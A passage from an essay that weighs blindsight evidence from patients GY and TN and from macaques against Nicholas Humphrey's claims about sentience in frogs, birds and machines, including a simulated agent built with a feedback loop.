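Phillips's opponents can accept that many patients are aware of something but deny that this awareness is a visual experience. Brogaard and Gatzia argue in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception* that the awareness is indirect and lacks the felt character of seeing. For instance, a person might notice an urge to answer "left" without having any visual impression of something on the left.

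The best-studied patient, GY, gives them some support. He lost almost all of his left striate cortex after a road accident when he was eight. Weiskrantz reports that when GY correctly judged which way a bar was moving, he said he did not "see" or "sense" it but "knew" that it had moved and in which direction. In another experiment, he judged the direction of a moving spot and pressed a separate key to report whether he had any experience of it, however slight. As the contrast fell, he reported experience much less often, but his judgments of direction stayed accurate. Phillips can attribute the missing reports to a strict criterion for reporting experience, but it is harder for him to explain why GY said he "knew" rather than "saw" on the trials where he was aware.

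Other patients describe their experience differently. *Lights from the Dark* describes tests in which SL could not make out any feature of the stimuli in the blind half of her visual field but had "a visual sensation that something appeared". Her report is a problem for the claim that what remains is never visual. Humphrey's inference works only if Helen was like GY, but the patients' experiences may differ, as their injuries do, and in that case nobody can say which of them she resembled.

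Phillips agrees with Brogaard and Gatzia that forced-choice tests are free of criterion bias, and this is why a cautious observer can do well on them. Their further objection, that a strict criterion therefore cannot account for forced-choice results, misses his point. A better objection is that a change of criterion should alter how often subjects say "yes" but not their sensitivity. In the example above, the "yes" answers to stimuli and to blanks together still imply a d′ of 1.5, the same value that produces the forced-choice score. If blindsight is only caution, both kinds of test should give the same d′.

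Paul Azzopardi and Cowey showed stationary striped patterns to GY, a patient with blindsight. He was significantly more sensitive to them in forced-choice tests than in yes/no tests, even after allowing for his response bias.

### Yoshida and Isa's monkeys

Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, ran the equivalent test on two macaques that had lost the striate cortex on the left. They designed it to fix flaws in Cowey and Stoerig's experiments, which had used different displays for the two tasks, run the tasks months apart, and not compared the results with responses to faint stimuli in normal vision. That comparison matters because a gap between locating and detecting can occur without brain damage. *Monkeys can point to objects they do not report seeing* (2013) describes how Lau Andersen and colleagues found such a gap in monkeys' peripheral vision.

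In the forced-choice task, a small spot appeared in one of two places and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes/no task, the same spot appeared on 30% of trials, and on the rest the monkey earned juice by keeping its eyes still. The researchers gave both tasks in the same session and used the forced-choice scores to calculate how often each monkey should have detected the spot. For example, a score of 94% implies that the monkey detected the spot on 88% of trials and guessed correctly on half of the others.

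| | Forced choice, correct | Yes/no, spot found | Expected from forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected half, monkey T | 94% | 51% | 88% |
| Affected half, monkey A | 92% | 58% | 85% |
| Normal half, faint spot, monkey T | 83% | 70% | 67% |
| Normal half, faint spot, monkey A | 91% | 84% | 82% |

The monkeys detected about as many faint spots in the normal half of their visual field as their forced-choice scores predicted. In the affected half, they sat still on many trials when they could have located the spot, so their vision there wasn't like looking at something dim.

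These percentages could still reflect caution, so Yoshida and Isa varied the proportion of trials that contained a spot. This changed how willing the monkeys were to move their eyes from block to block, which let the researchers estimate sensitivity separately from willingness. Over about 10,000 trials in the affected half, both monkeys were significantly less sensitive in the yes/no task than in the forced choice. With faint spots in the normal half, their sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two tasks. The monkeys were not cautious in the affected half and, if anything, leaned towards "yes", although this was statistically clear in only one of them.

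A fixed, strict criterion therefore does not explain the result. Phillips can give a more complicated answer, because he holds that the criterion in blindsight is unstable as well as strict, specifically for stationary stimuli. Instability would lower sensitivity in a yes/no test without affecting forced choice. If the criterion in the worked example varied with a standard deviation of 1, the measured yes/no d′ would drop from 1.5 to 1.5/√2, or about 1.06, and the forced-choice score would remain 86%. This could account for GY. To account for the monkeys as well, the criterion would have to vary for stimuli in the affected half of the visual field but not for faint spots in the normal half. That is possible, since an animal has had little practice in judging such odd signals, but it makes the explanation much less simple than caution alone.

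Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau, who replied to Phillips in 2021, would not be greatly troubled if the criterion turned out to be responsible. They accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli, and think blindsight is important because patients' awareness is so much worse than their sensitivity would suggest. They also deny that criterion effects always concern reporting. The brain has to sort signals from noise, and after an injury it might misclassify real signals as noise before the person experiences anything. A patient who then reported seeing nothing would be correct. This seems right as a matter of logic, so finding a strict criterion would not by itself establish Phillips's view.

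None of this is direct evidence of what the monkeys experienced. Sepe, Panormita and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque* that a monkey cannot explicitly deny seeing something, so researchers define blindsight in monkeys as a difference between two tasks. The monkeys' yes/no answers were better than chance, which Yoshida and Isa say could reflect either unconscious guessing or the vague feeling some patients describe that something is happening. They lean towards a complete absence of awareness because the spots they showed the monkeys were stationary. With moving stimuli, GY often has that feeling, and the difference between his two sensitivities disappears.

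If Helen was like GY, she was in the conditions where awareness is most likely, because she spent her days running around an arena, where nearly everything moved across her eyes. But when experimenters later showed moving lights to Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys, the animals still classed the lights as blanks.

### Patient TN

All the monkeys in these experiments had normal vision in half of the visual field, but Helen had almost none. The person most like her is TN, who lost his sight at 52, when two strokes 36 days apart destroyed the visual cortex on the left and then on the right. *Neural correlates of body and face perception* says he walked with a stick and needed another person to guide him. According to *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input*, experimenters gave him a standard test with small white discs at 64 positions, some flickering and some steady, and he could not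 report any of them.

In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues took away TN's stick and asked him to walk down a long corridor with boxes, chairs and other obstacles in it. He got to the end without hitting anything. *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008) reports that brain imaging had found no working visual cortex. Boing Boing's *Blindsight* (2015) quotes a BBC report that TN said he had seen nothing and was not aware of having stepped around things. He thought he had walked straight down the corridor.

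This is the best human evidence that an animal could do much of what Helen did in her arena without knowing that it was seeing. But TN is an imperfect match for Helen. Humphrey says TN's strokes did relatively little damage beyond the striate cortex, whereas *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input* reports that the damage on the left reached well into the temporal and parietal lobes. It also reports some spared tissue in the lingual gyrus, a fold of cortex that contains part of the striate area.

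More recently, De Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna watched TN in natural settings and found that he could detect coloured objects, especially red ones (*On the bright side of blindsight*, 2025). Detection was slow and took effort, but he reported being fully aware of the colour. Humphrey adds that TN recognises facial expressions and the movements of living things. According to The Psychologist, the team suspects that formal tests are poor at revealing such abilities and would like other patients to be re-examined.

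This fits Humphrey's revised view of Helen, since TN knows that the thing in front of him is red but denies having any visual sensation of it. Humphrey thinks such knowledge is easier to notice in the absence of normal vision, but that can't be the whole explanation, because TN had no normal vision in 2008 either, when he denied knowing that he had avoided anything. He may since have learned to use his remaining vision, as Helen did, or some damaged cortex may have recovered. Walking past a chair may also be easier to do without awareness than naming a colour.

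Phillips could cite the same patient at least as plausibly in support of his own view. The man's vision is severely damaged, but when people give him time and ask in the right way, he says that he is fully aware of red. That sounds like very poor conscious vision. When he says he has no visual sensations, he might mean only that what he has now is nothing like the sight he remembers.

The way TN describes red when he is certain of it would separate the two accounts. Experimenters could show him coloured objects that he identifies easily, mixed with grey ones and trials with no object, and ask him each time to rate how sure he is of the colour and how much it looks like anything to him. If Phillips is right, the ratings for appearance should rise as the colours get stronger and TN's answers more accurate, even if they never rise very far. Humphrey should expect TN to become completely sure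 that an object is red and still say that it doesn't look like anything. Caution about whether anything was there would not explain that answer, because TN would have no doubt that something was. Phillips could still say that TN was using "looks like" in too demanding a sense, but signal detection theory would give him little help in defending this.

Researchers could have only partly tested whether Helen had visual experience. Monkeys can show something like uncertainty. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, animals searched with their eyes for a hidden target area, and a visual signal appeared when they found it. They stopped searching if the signal appeared in the normal half of the visual field but continued if it appeared in the affected half. An experimenter might have trained Helen to show how sure she was that there was a currant in front of her, but nobody has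 worked out how to ask a monkey separately whether the currant looks like anything.

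## From Helen to frogs and machines

In 2025 Humphrey used Helen to explain the frog, reversing a comparison he had made in 1970. He compares film of her reaching for peanuts with film of a bullfrog catching ants with its tongue. He argues that both animals see with the midbrain, Helen because she had lost her cortical visual system and the frog because it never had one. He assumes that there was nothing it was like for Helen to see, despite her skill, and concludes that there is nothing it is like for a frog to see either. He thinks a frog probably has no felt tastes, sounds or pains, and that the same is true of most animals on Earth.

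Even if Helen had no visual sensations, the argument still depends on assuming that she saw in roughly the way a frog does, and that anything a monkey's midbrain cannot do, a frog's cannot do either.

### The surviving routes through the thalamus

Schmid, Mrowka and colleagues (2010), in *Blindsight depends on the lateral geniculate nucleus*, tested the first assumption on two macaques that had lost part of V1 on one side. When a small rotating checkerboard appeared in the blind area, other visual areas of the cortex still responded, at about 20% of their normal strength. The monkeys also looked at roughly half of the high-contrast spots shown there. The researchers then used a drug to temporarily silence the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay station in the thalamus. The cortical responses fell to less than 5% of normal, and the monkeys stopped finding the spots. They could still find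 spots in the unaffected half of the visual field, so the drug had not just made them drowsy.

The superior colliculus was intact throughout. If it could support blindsight without the thalamus, some of the ability should have survived the injection.

Kinoshita, Kato and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting the circuit for blindsight to reveal the critical role of pulvinar*, reached a conclusion more favourable to Humphrey. To block only the cells that run from the colliculus to the pulvinar, another part of the thalamus, they injected one virus at each end of the pathway, so that only cells connecting the two places picked up both. They then gave the monkeys a drug that stopped those cells from transmitting. About ten days later, the monkeys' eye movements to some parts of the blind field became slower and less accurate. The effect was moderate, but it shows that the colliculus contributes.

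The size of the lesions may explain much of the difference. Many geniculate cells die after an animal loses V1, because they lose the area they connect to. Schmid's monkeys had lost only part of V1 on one side, whereas one of Kinoshita's had lost virtually all of it and the other most of it. In Kinoshita's monkeys, only 18% to 34% remained of the type of geniculate cell thought to connect directly to other visual areas. Helen's lesion was more like theirs, so the midbrain probably mattered more to her than it did to Schmid's animals. It would help to know how many of her geniculate cells survived. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 311*, Humphrey recalls that Weiskrantz eventually had Helen killed to examine her brain, but he doesn't mention what the examination found.

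Kinoshita and colleagues think that even the route through the colliculus continues beyond the midbrain, through the pulvinar to the cortex. In people, the evidence favours a route through the geniculate. Ajina and Bridge (2018), in *Blindsight relies on a functional connection between hMT+ and the lateral geniculate*, scanned 14 patients with damage to V1 on one side. Only those with blindsight had a working connection between the geniculate and a cortical area that responds to motion.

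Monkey S had almost no V1, yet much of the rest of her visual cortex remained in order. Bridge et al. found that activity in her motion area rose and fell in step with activity in the same areas as in other monkeys, including a part of the frontal lobe that helps direct the eyes. Two patches in her temporal lobe responded to pictures of monkey faces, although the researchers did not check whether scrambled pictures would have produced the same response. The fibres from her thalamus to the motion area looked healthy, but the scans traced at least ten times fewer of them than in other monkeys.

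So Helen's visual system differed from a frog's. She had lost one visual area but probably still had some use of many of the thirty or more areas it feeds, none of which a frog has, by Humphrey's own account.

He could reply that this strengthens his case, because if Helen had no visual sensations even with all that cortex, a frog should be even less likely to have them. But this depends on the second assumption, that the midbrain is no more capable in a frog than in a monkey. The midbrain may have produced visual sensations in our distant ancestors, and the cortex may have taken over the job in mammals. Similarly, if a company moves its accounts department from the basement to the third floor and the third floor then burns down, it has no accounts department, although people still work in the basement. A company with only a basement could still keep accounts there. A frog's tectum is its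 main visual organ, whereas Helen's colliculus had spent her life working alongside a much larger system.

Birds make it even harder to base the conclusion on anatomy. They have no mammalian striate cortex, although parts of their forebrain do similar work, and Humphrey believes that birds are sentient. He therefore needs other reasons for considering birds sentient but not frogs.

We also can't learn much about pain from Helen's case. She lost a brain area that deals with vision, and nobody suggests that she stopped feeling pain or tasting currants.

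### Why Humphrey draws the line at warm blood

Humphrey's other reasons concern body temperature and behaviour. He suspects that sentience arrived with warm-blooded animals about 200 million years ago. Warm blood let animals stay active at night and in winter, which he thinks gave them a more independent life and more use for a sense of self. It also made their nerves faster. Conduction speed rises by about 5% per degree Celsius, so nerves conduct about 2.9 times as fast at 37°C as at 15°C (1.05²² ≈ 2.9). Signals then take less time to go round a feedback loop, and Humphrey thinks this could have started the self-sustaining activity he calls the ipsundrum.

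But warmth also speeds up the nerve cells' responses. If everything runs k times faster, his loop equation becomes dx/dt = kF(x(t), x(t − τ/k)). Measuring time on a faster clock, s = kt, turns this back into dx/ds = F(x(s), x(s − τ)), which is the equation for the cold brain. The warm loop goes through the same patterns as the cold one, only faster. To produce a new kind of activity, warmth would have to shorten the delay by a larger factor than it speeds up the cells, and Humphrey gives no reason to expect that. A lizard basking in the sun can also be about as warm as a mammal.

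Humphrey also uses behavioural evidence. He reasons that if sensations give an animal a self that it values, it should seek them out for their own sake, which he calls qualiaphilia, and treat others of its kind as having selves too. He thinks that chimpanzees, dogs and parrots behave like this and that lizards, frogs and lobsters do not. He also excludes octopuses, which he regards as highly intelligent, because he sees no sign that they enjoy sensations or care about one another's. On The Jim Rutt Show he discussed the biologist Lars Chittka's view that bumblebees roll balls around for fun, and said the evidence had not convinced him.

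These signs may be reasonable evidence that a dog is sentient, but their absence is much weaker evidence that a frog isn't, because an animal could feel pain without being playful or sociable. The Royal Institution's page for Humphrey's 2023 lecture, *How did consciousness evolve?*, describes his view as controversial and at odds with broad scientific opinion.

He applies similar reasoning to newborn babies. V1 is still acquiring much of its insulation in the first six months of life, and he takes this as a compelling reason to think that babies begin with something like blindsight. But newborns do have a V1, even though it is immature, and the study he cites also found that it was more developed at birth than other visual areas.

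### What Humphrey thinks about machines

Humphrey now divides animals into three classes. Worms and jellyfish are unconscious. Bees, octopuses and frogs are cognitively conscious, so they can weigh up what they perceive, but they feel nothing. Parrots, dogs and people have both cognitive consciousness and sentience. He thinks cognitive consciousness is fairly simple to engineer and says artificial intelligence already incorporates versions of it. On this view, some machines are roughly comparable to frogs, and to Helen in her vision.

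Humphrey had thought otherwise ten years earlier. In *The Colossus Is A BFG*, Humphrey (2015) wrote that nobody had yet designed a machine with introspective access, the ability to know and report what is on one's mind, and that without it a machine that could speak would have nothing to say. He expected this to change once machines had to work with people and one another, because they would then need to understand other minds. Their designers, or the machines themselves, might copy nature's solution and install an "inner eye".

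He doesn't say which systems changed his mind, and the two statements may be about slightly different things. A program can hold information in a shared workspace and use it to choose an action without being able to accurately describe what it is doing. It can also talk fluently about its thoughts without having examined them.

His view of sentience has been steadier. In *Sentience*, Humphrey (2023) sees no necessary connection between intelligence and feeling. He mentions Daniel Hillis's suggestion that the World Wide Web might already have become conscious simply because it is so complex, but doubts that sentience arises this way. He thinks natural selection had to build special circuitry for it, so a machine would need something similar. He does not think a sentient machine is impossible, and unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 302* reports that he sees potential benefits in developing sentient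 AI.

He also thinks sentience is all or nothing. On The Jim Rutt Show he compared its onset to the howl when a microphone gets too close to a loudspeaker, and said that machines were not yet sentient. He thought they might learn to understand other minds by a different route. In his view, a machine with only cognitive consciousness would be interesting to deal with but would not need rights.

If he is right, making a system more capable won't gradually make it sentient. But this claim is no better supported than his theory of the circuitry.

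### Block's superblindsight

The idea that a mind could have access without feeling draws heavily on the work of the philosopher Ned Block. In 1995 he distinguished two kinds of consciousness, both present in ordinary seeing. Information is access-conscious when a creature can report it, reason about it and use it to guide flexible behaviour. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it.

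Ordinary blindsight is a poor example of access without experience, because patients such as DB usually have to be pressed to guess. Block therefore imagined a patient who had learned to prompt himself. In this "superblindsight", the knowledge that there is an X on the left comes to him as the answer to a problem might, and he can talk about it and act on it, but he has no visual experience of the X. The closest known case is TN, who remarks on red objects without prompting, though he does this for only some of what is in front of him.

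Humphrey's middle class of animals is in much the same position as Block's patient, but Humphrey and Block disagree about the opposite case, experience without access. Block holds that this can occur. For example, someone may notice the hum of a refrigerator only when it stops, and feel that they had been hearing it all along. Humphrey finds this incoherent. He asks how we would know that we had a sensation if we had no access to it, and why it would matter. On his view, a machine that had a feeling but no subject aware of it would not count as conscious.

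This is a fair challenge, but Humphrey overstates Block's view. On The Jim Rutt Show, he described Block as thinking that sensations are not accessible. Block claims only that they need not be accessed, so he can still say that they usually are.

### Is access enough?

Some supporters of global workspace theory hold that nothing is left to explain once information is available throughout the system. Bernard Baars, who proposed the theory, wrote that phenomenal consciousness "is the same as access consciousness". Everything we learn about other people's experience comes from what they can report, remember and act on. An extra ingredient that made no difference to any of these would be undetectable, so these supporters see no reason to believe in it. On this view, if Helen really was weighing up two ways round an obstacle, she consciously saw it. A machine with the right sort of workspace would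 also be conscious.

DB is consistent with this position, because what he knew about his blind field seems not to have reached his workspace. TN is harder to explain, because if he has full access to an object's redness and still has no visual experience of it, access cannot be enough for experience. A workspace theorist could answer, much as Phillips might, that TN does see red, only very poorly.

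Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, take the opposite position. They argue that a conscious state must have both access and phenomenal content, and that information with only one of these is processed unconsciously. In their example, an AI system could have access to its own internal states, but this would not necessarily make it conscious or give those states any felt quality. If Humphrey is right about what frogs lack, they would therefore not call frogs conscious at all, nor the machines he calls cognitively conscious.

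Mudrik and colleagues deny that their proposal is merely about words, and they may be right about the science of consciousness in general. For machines, though, it is almost entirely about words. They and Humphrey agree that access doesn't guarantee feeling, and disagree about whether access alone should be called "consciousness". Humphrey's disagreement with Baars has practical consequences, because the two could inspect the same machine, agree on everything it does, and still differ about whether it could suffer.

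### A small agent with an ipsundrum

In February 2026 an independent engineer, Aishik Sanyal, built a simple version of Humphrey's loop into a simulated agent. Sanyal (2026), in *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, started from a Request Confirmation Network, a program that carries out an action by asking its lower-level parts to confirm what the sensors are picking up. He compared three variants:

- the basic network
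- the network with a feedback loop that keeps a sensory signal going
- the network with the loop and an "affect" component, which keeps track of a simulated bodily budget and of how good or bad, and how arousing, things are

The agent moved around small grids and corridors and did not learn. The strength of the loop is α = d + (1 − d)ghπ, where d is the share of its activity that the loop retains from one step to the next, and g, h and π set how strongly the output feeds back into the input. In the simplest, linear case, the activity left by a stimulus after n steps is proportional to αⁿ. With α at 0.9, about 35% is left after ten steps, and with α at 0.5 only about 0.1%.

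Sanyal then did to the agent roughly what Weiskrantz had done to Helen. Partway through a run, he disabled the loop by setting α to zero. Total sensory activity over the next 150 steps fell by 27.9% in the variant with affect and by 20.3% in the one with the loop alone. It did not change in the basic network, which had no loop. These percentages understate the effect, because the sensor also receives a constant background input, which probably accounts for most of the remaining activity. The result confirms that the program works as intended, but as Sanyal acknowledges, it is partly circular, since he had put the loop there to make activity persist.

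The behavioural results are more revealing. In 200 steps of free exploration, the agent with affect stopped and turned on the spot to look around an average of 31.4 times, compared with 0.9 without affect. After a single contact with something harmful, it planned cautious turns for about 90 steps, while the other variants did so for only 5. In Sanyal's version of Humphrey's test for qualiaphilia, it also kept choosing a scenic corridor over a dull one even after the scenic one was no longer new.

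Sanyal programmed scenic features to top up the agent's bodily budget, and the agent chose its actions partly by how they would affect that budget. An observer who saw only the behaviour might conclude that the agent was curious, wary and fond of pleasant sights. Sanyal does not claim that any of the variants is conscious, or that Humphrey's tests detect sentience.

The affect component produced these behaviours. The loop, which corresponds to Humphrey's theory of sensation, made almost no difference to any of them on its own. A machine can therefore pass a version of Humphrey's tests for reasons that have little to do with what the tests are supposed to detect. This doesn't refute Humphrey, because his ipsundrum is a far more complex pattern than one number going round a circuit.

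### Looking inside instead

Sanyal took his approach from a 2025 paper by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, "Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems". As Sanyal describes it, researchers start from scientific theories of consciousness and work out which features each theory implies a conscious system should have, such as feedback within its sensory processing. They then look for these features in an AI system's design and, where possible, remove them to test what they do. No single feature is decisive, but each makes it somewhat more or less likely that the system is conscious. Behaviour alone counts for little because designers can build systems that imitate it.

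This is a better way to study machines than watching them perform, but the answer still depends on how much one trusts the theories. Suppose someone thinks the theory that a workspace is enough for consciousness has a one-in-three chance of being true. If they find a workspace in a machine, they should be about one-third confident that the machine is conscious, unless another theory also supports that conclusion. Humphrey would give the workspace theory almost no weight as an account of feeling, so the same discovery would barely change his view.

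### Why the comparison with Helen is limited

Bensemann and Witbrock (2021), in *The effects of implementing phenomenology in a deep neural network*, had already cited blindsight as evidence that classifying images does not require experience, in people or in neural networks. This is plausible for simple tasks. But patients with blindsight do much worse than people with normal sight, so their successes do not show that a brain could do everything sighted people do without visual experience. The damage also removed a great deal of visual processing, so they may do worse for that reason rather than because they lack experience.

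Helen gives us a good reason not to infer experience from skill, and the same caution applies to a robot that crosses a cluttered room or a program that describes a photograph.

It is much harder to conclude from Helen's case that machines feel nothing. Humphrey's view of her depends on reports from people with similar brains and injuries. A computer has no striate cortex, and nobody has a brain built like a computer, so no human reports can stand in for its own. A language model can produce reports itself, but it has learned from human descriptions of experience and could repeat them whether or not it had any experience. Sanyal could switch off his agent's loop and measure exactly what changed, but he had no counterpart to DB who could tell him whether the loop had ever felt like anything.
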